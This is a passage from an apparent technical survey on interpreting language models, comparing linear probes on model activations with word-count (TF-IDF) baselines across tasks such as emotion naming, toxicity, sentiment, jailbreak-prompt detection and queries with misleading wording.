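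The geometry was also partly similar. The directions for pain and fear, each measured against neutral sentences, had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 in the language models and between 0.54 and 0.61 in the static vectors. Pain and sadness were less alike in the static vectors (0.10 to 0.19) than in the language models (0.38).

An average of word vectors is one way to represent a whole text without its word order. The more common way is to count the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains the usual method, called TF-IDF. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The number is higher the more often the word occurs in the text and lower if the word occurs in most texts. One common formula is

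tf-idf(w, d) = (count of w in d) × log(N / number of texts containing w),

where d is the text and N is the number of texts. A linear classifier then learns one weight for each word. Many versions also count pairs of adjacent words or short sequences of letters. For predicting whether a prompt was unsafe, letter sequences made the best text-only classifier in that study.

A word-count baseline receives every word of the text, unlike the single-word baselines used for part of speech, so a probe on the model's vectors cannot outperform it by having access to more words. Any advantage must come from how the words combine, from what the model learned about them in training, or from the probe learning more easily from the model's vectors.

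Negation illustrates the limits of counting. Suppose a linear classifier calls a text positive when its score is above zero. The score is a constant b plus a weight for each word. If "good" is positive and "not good" is negative, then

b + w_good > 0 and b + w_not + w_good < 0,

so the weight for "not" must be negative. But if "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive, the same reasoning requires that weight to be positive. No choice of weights gets all four right. Counting adjacent pairs solves this example, because "not bad" then has its own weight, but it doesn't help with "not at all bad" unless that longer phrase also has a weight.

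A layer-zero baseline also needs more care when the probe is applied to whole texts. Many probes of large language models use the vector of the last token in the prompt. In a chat prompt, this is often a formatting token that is the same in every example, so its layer-zero vector contains no information about the text. A useful layer-zero baseline has to combine the vectors of all the words, which makes it another version of the word-count baseline.

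### Ten emotions in Llama 3.2

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) got almost identical results from the two kinds of baseline in *From Encoding to Generation*, a study of emotion. They used 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for "angry". They averaged Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's vectors over the tokens of each description and trained a linear probe at every layer.

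| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Token embeddings (layer zero) | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beats guessing by more than 50 percentage points, but it beats word counts by only 9 points, or 72 of the 800 test descriptions. It makes 20% fewer errors than word counts do, whereas context reduced ELMo's errors on part of speech by 66%. Counting words is therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's success at naming emotions.

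The average also combines very different cases. Bollepally and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell two emotions apart, where guessing scores 50%.

| Pair | Word counts | Model's vectors | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid, terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | −3% |
| Angry, furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | 9% |
| Devastated, sad | 66.7% | 75.5% | 26% |
| Sad, hopeful | 88.1% | 97.5% | 79% |
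| Lonely, furious | 92.7% | 98.8% | 84% |
| Furious, grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | 84% |

The model's vectors remove about four fifths of the errors that remain after counting words when the emotions are clearly different, but they hardly help with near-synonyms. A person who saw a tornado could reasonably choose "afraid" or "terrified", so it may be impossible for any classifier to do much better on that pair. If many of the remaining errors are unavoidable, the 20% reduction on the full task understates what the model adds.

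### Toxicity and sentiment

Word counts account for much more of a probe's performance on some properties than on others. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to other models, using unlabeled texts to match each model's vectors with Qwen's. They compared the transferred probes with a classifier that used counts of words and adjacent word pairs. The table gives the AUROC of the original probes, the transferred probes and the classifier.

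| Property | Word counts | Original probe, Qwen2.5-7B | Transferred to Qwen2.5-3B | Transferred to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

Word counts do well on toxicity, where insults and slurs are strong clues, and worse on sentiment. They beat every probe on jailbreak attempts, prompts meant to make a model break its rules. The original probes are the fairer comparison, since the transferred ones had no labelled examples from the model they were tested on. The original probes' lead over word counts is about twice as large on sentiment (0.141) as on toxicity (0.073). The proportional gains are much closer, with 85% fewer wrongly ordered pairs on sentiment and 75% fewer on toxicity.

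Lee and Kondor attribute the difference to sentiment's dependence on how words combine, and give "not bad" as an example. Their baseline counted pairs of adjacent words, so it could have learned that phrase if it was common enough in the training data. Sarcasm and longer-distance negation are better examples. Vocabulary also plays a part, because a word-count classifier, like the one-hot probes for part of speech, has to learn every word from the labelled data. Word counts reached only 0.710 on sentiment with 500 labelled examples, compared with about 0.84 with the full training set.

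Lee and Kondor ran two further tests that changed the vocabulary. In the first, they removed every test example containing any of the 50 words most useful to the word-count classifier. In the second, they chose positive and negative examples with similar vocabularies. The probe in this table is the one transferred to Qwen2.5-3B, and the standard scores differ slightly from those above.

| Test set | Toxicity, word counts | Toxicity, probe | Sentiment, word counts | Sentiment, probe |
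|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.845 | 0.966 |
| Without the 50 words | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.702 | 0.944 |
| Matched vocabulary | 0.706 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.969 |

Word counts did so well on toxicity largely because of a few words. The probe did not need those words, since it scored slightly higher without them than on the standard test. But its score fell by 0.10 on matched vocabulary, which suggests that it also relied partly on which words occurred.

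The design of the first test puts word counts at a disadvantage, because it removes the words most useful to the classifier. The test also doesn't rule out all lexical explanations. A probe could recognise a rare insult from its similarity to common ones, just as static embeddings made it possible to tag the parts of speech of unseen words. A baseline that averages static vectors would have tested this, but the study doesn't include one.

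The first test could not be run on jailbreak attempts because every positive example contained at least one of the 50 words. With matched vocabulary, word counts still scored 0.828, and the transferred probe scored 0.778. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything about a user's intentions.

### Queries with misleading wording

Removing useful words makes a test less informative about words, but it doesn't set the words against the right answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this with queries to an AI assistant. Their probes predicted three things about each query before the model began its answer:

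- **Source:** whether the assistant already has the information or must retrieve it from outside.
- **Transformation:** whether it can report the information directly or must calculate or compare something.
- **World effect:** whether the request only asks for information or changes something, as a booking does.

They trained on 1,600 queries and tested on 920 others. They also wrote 220 queries whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions. For example, one query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the query. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right, which guessing would do one time in eight.

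| Input to the classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same, plus letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 58.2% |

The misleading queries provide information that the main test cannot, as swapped subjects and objects did for grammatical roles. In ordinary queries, wording and meaning usually agree, and the exceptions are too rare to affect the average much. If 5% of ordinary queries were misleading, Llama's 22-point lead on them would add only about one point to its overall lead over word counts.

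E5 is a useful baseline because it is itself a contextual model, trained to give similar texts similar vectors. It scores no better than word counts on the misleading queries, so access to word order is evidently not enough. A linear classifier must be able to get something from the larger models' vectors that it cannot get from E5's.

The size of the advantage again depends on the measure. Llama's lead over the best baseline on each test grows from 8 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading queries, but its relative error reduction falls from 57% to 36% because Llama also makes many more errors. All four models lose at least 30 points from the main test to the misleading queries, so their probes relied partly on the same cues as word counts, or had difficulty with queries unlike those they were trained on.

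The Llama probe's advantage over word counts varied across the three labels. On queries designed to mislead about transformation, word counts were right 44% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the probe was right 67% of the time. On source, the scores were 61% and 73%. The probe scored highest on world effect, at 97% against 79% for word counts. But the labelling rules for world effect follow the literal verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user obviously wants to book one. A probe that identified the main verb could therefore do very well on this label without representing what the user wants.

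Choo and colleagues fixed the 220 queries before testing any classifier, so the baselines' low scores don't come from choosing queries they had got wrong. But one language model wrote the queries and another checked them, which may have given them a recognisable style. There are also far too few queries to show how often wording misleads in real requests. Barenholtz proposes similar tests for the space-and-time dispute, using places and people whose location or date differs from what their names suggest. New London, in Connecticut, would be one such place. A probe that put it in New England would be better evidence of a map than many correct predictions for places whose names already suggest their location.
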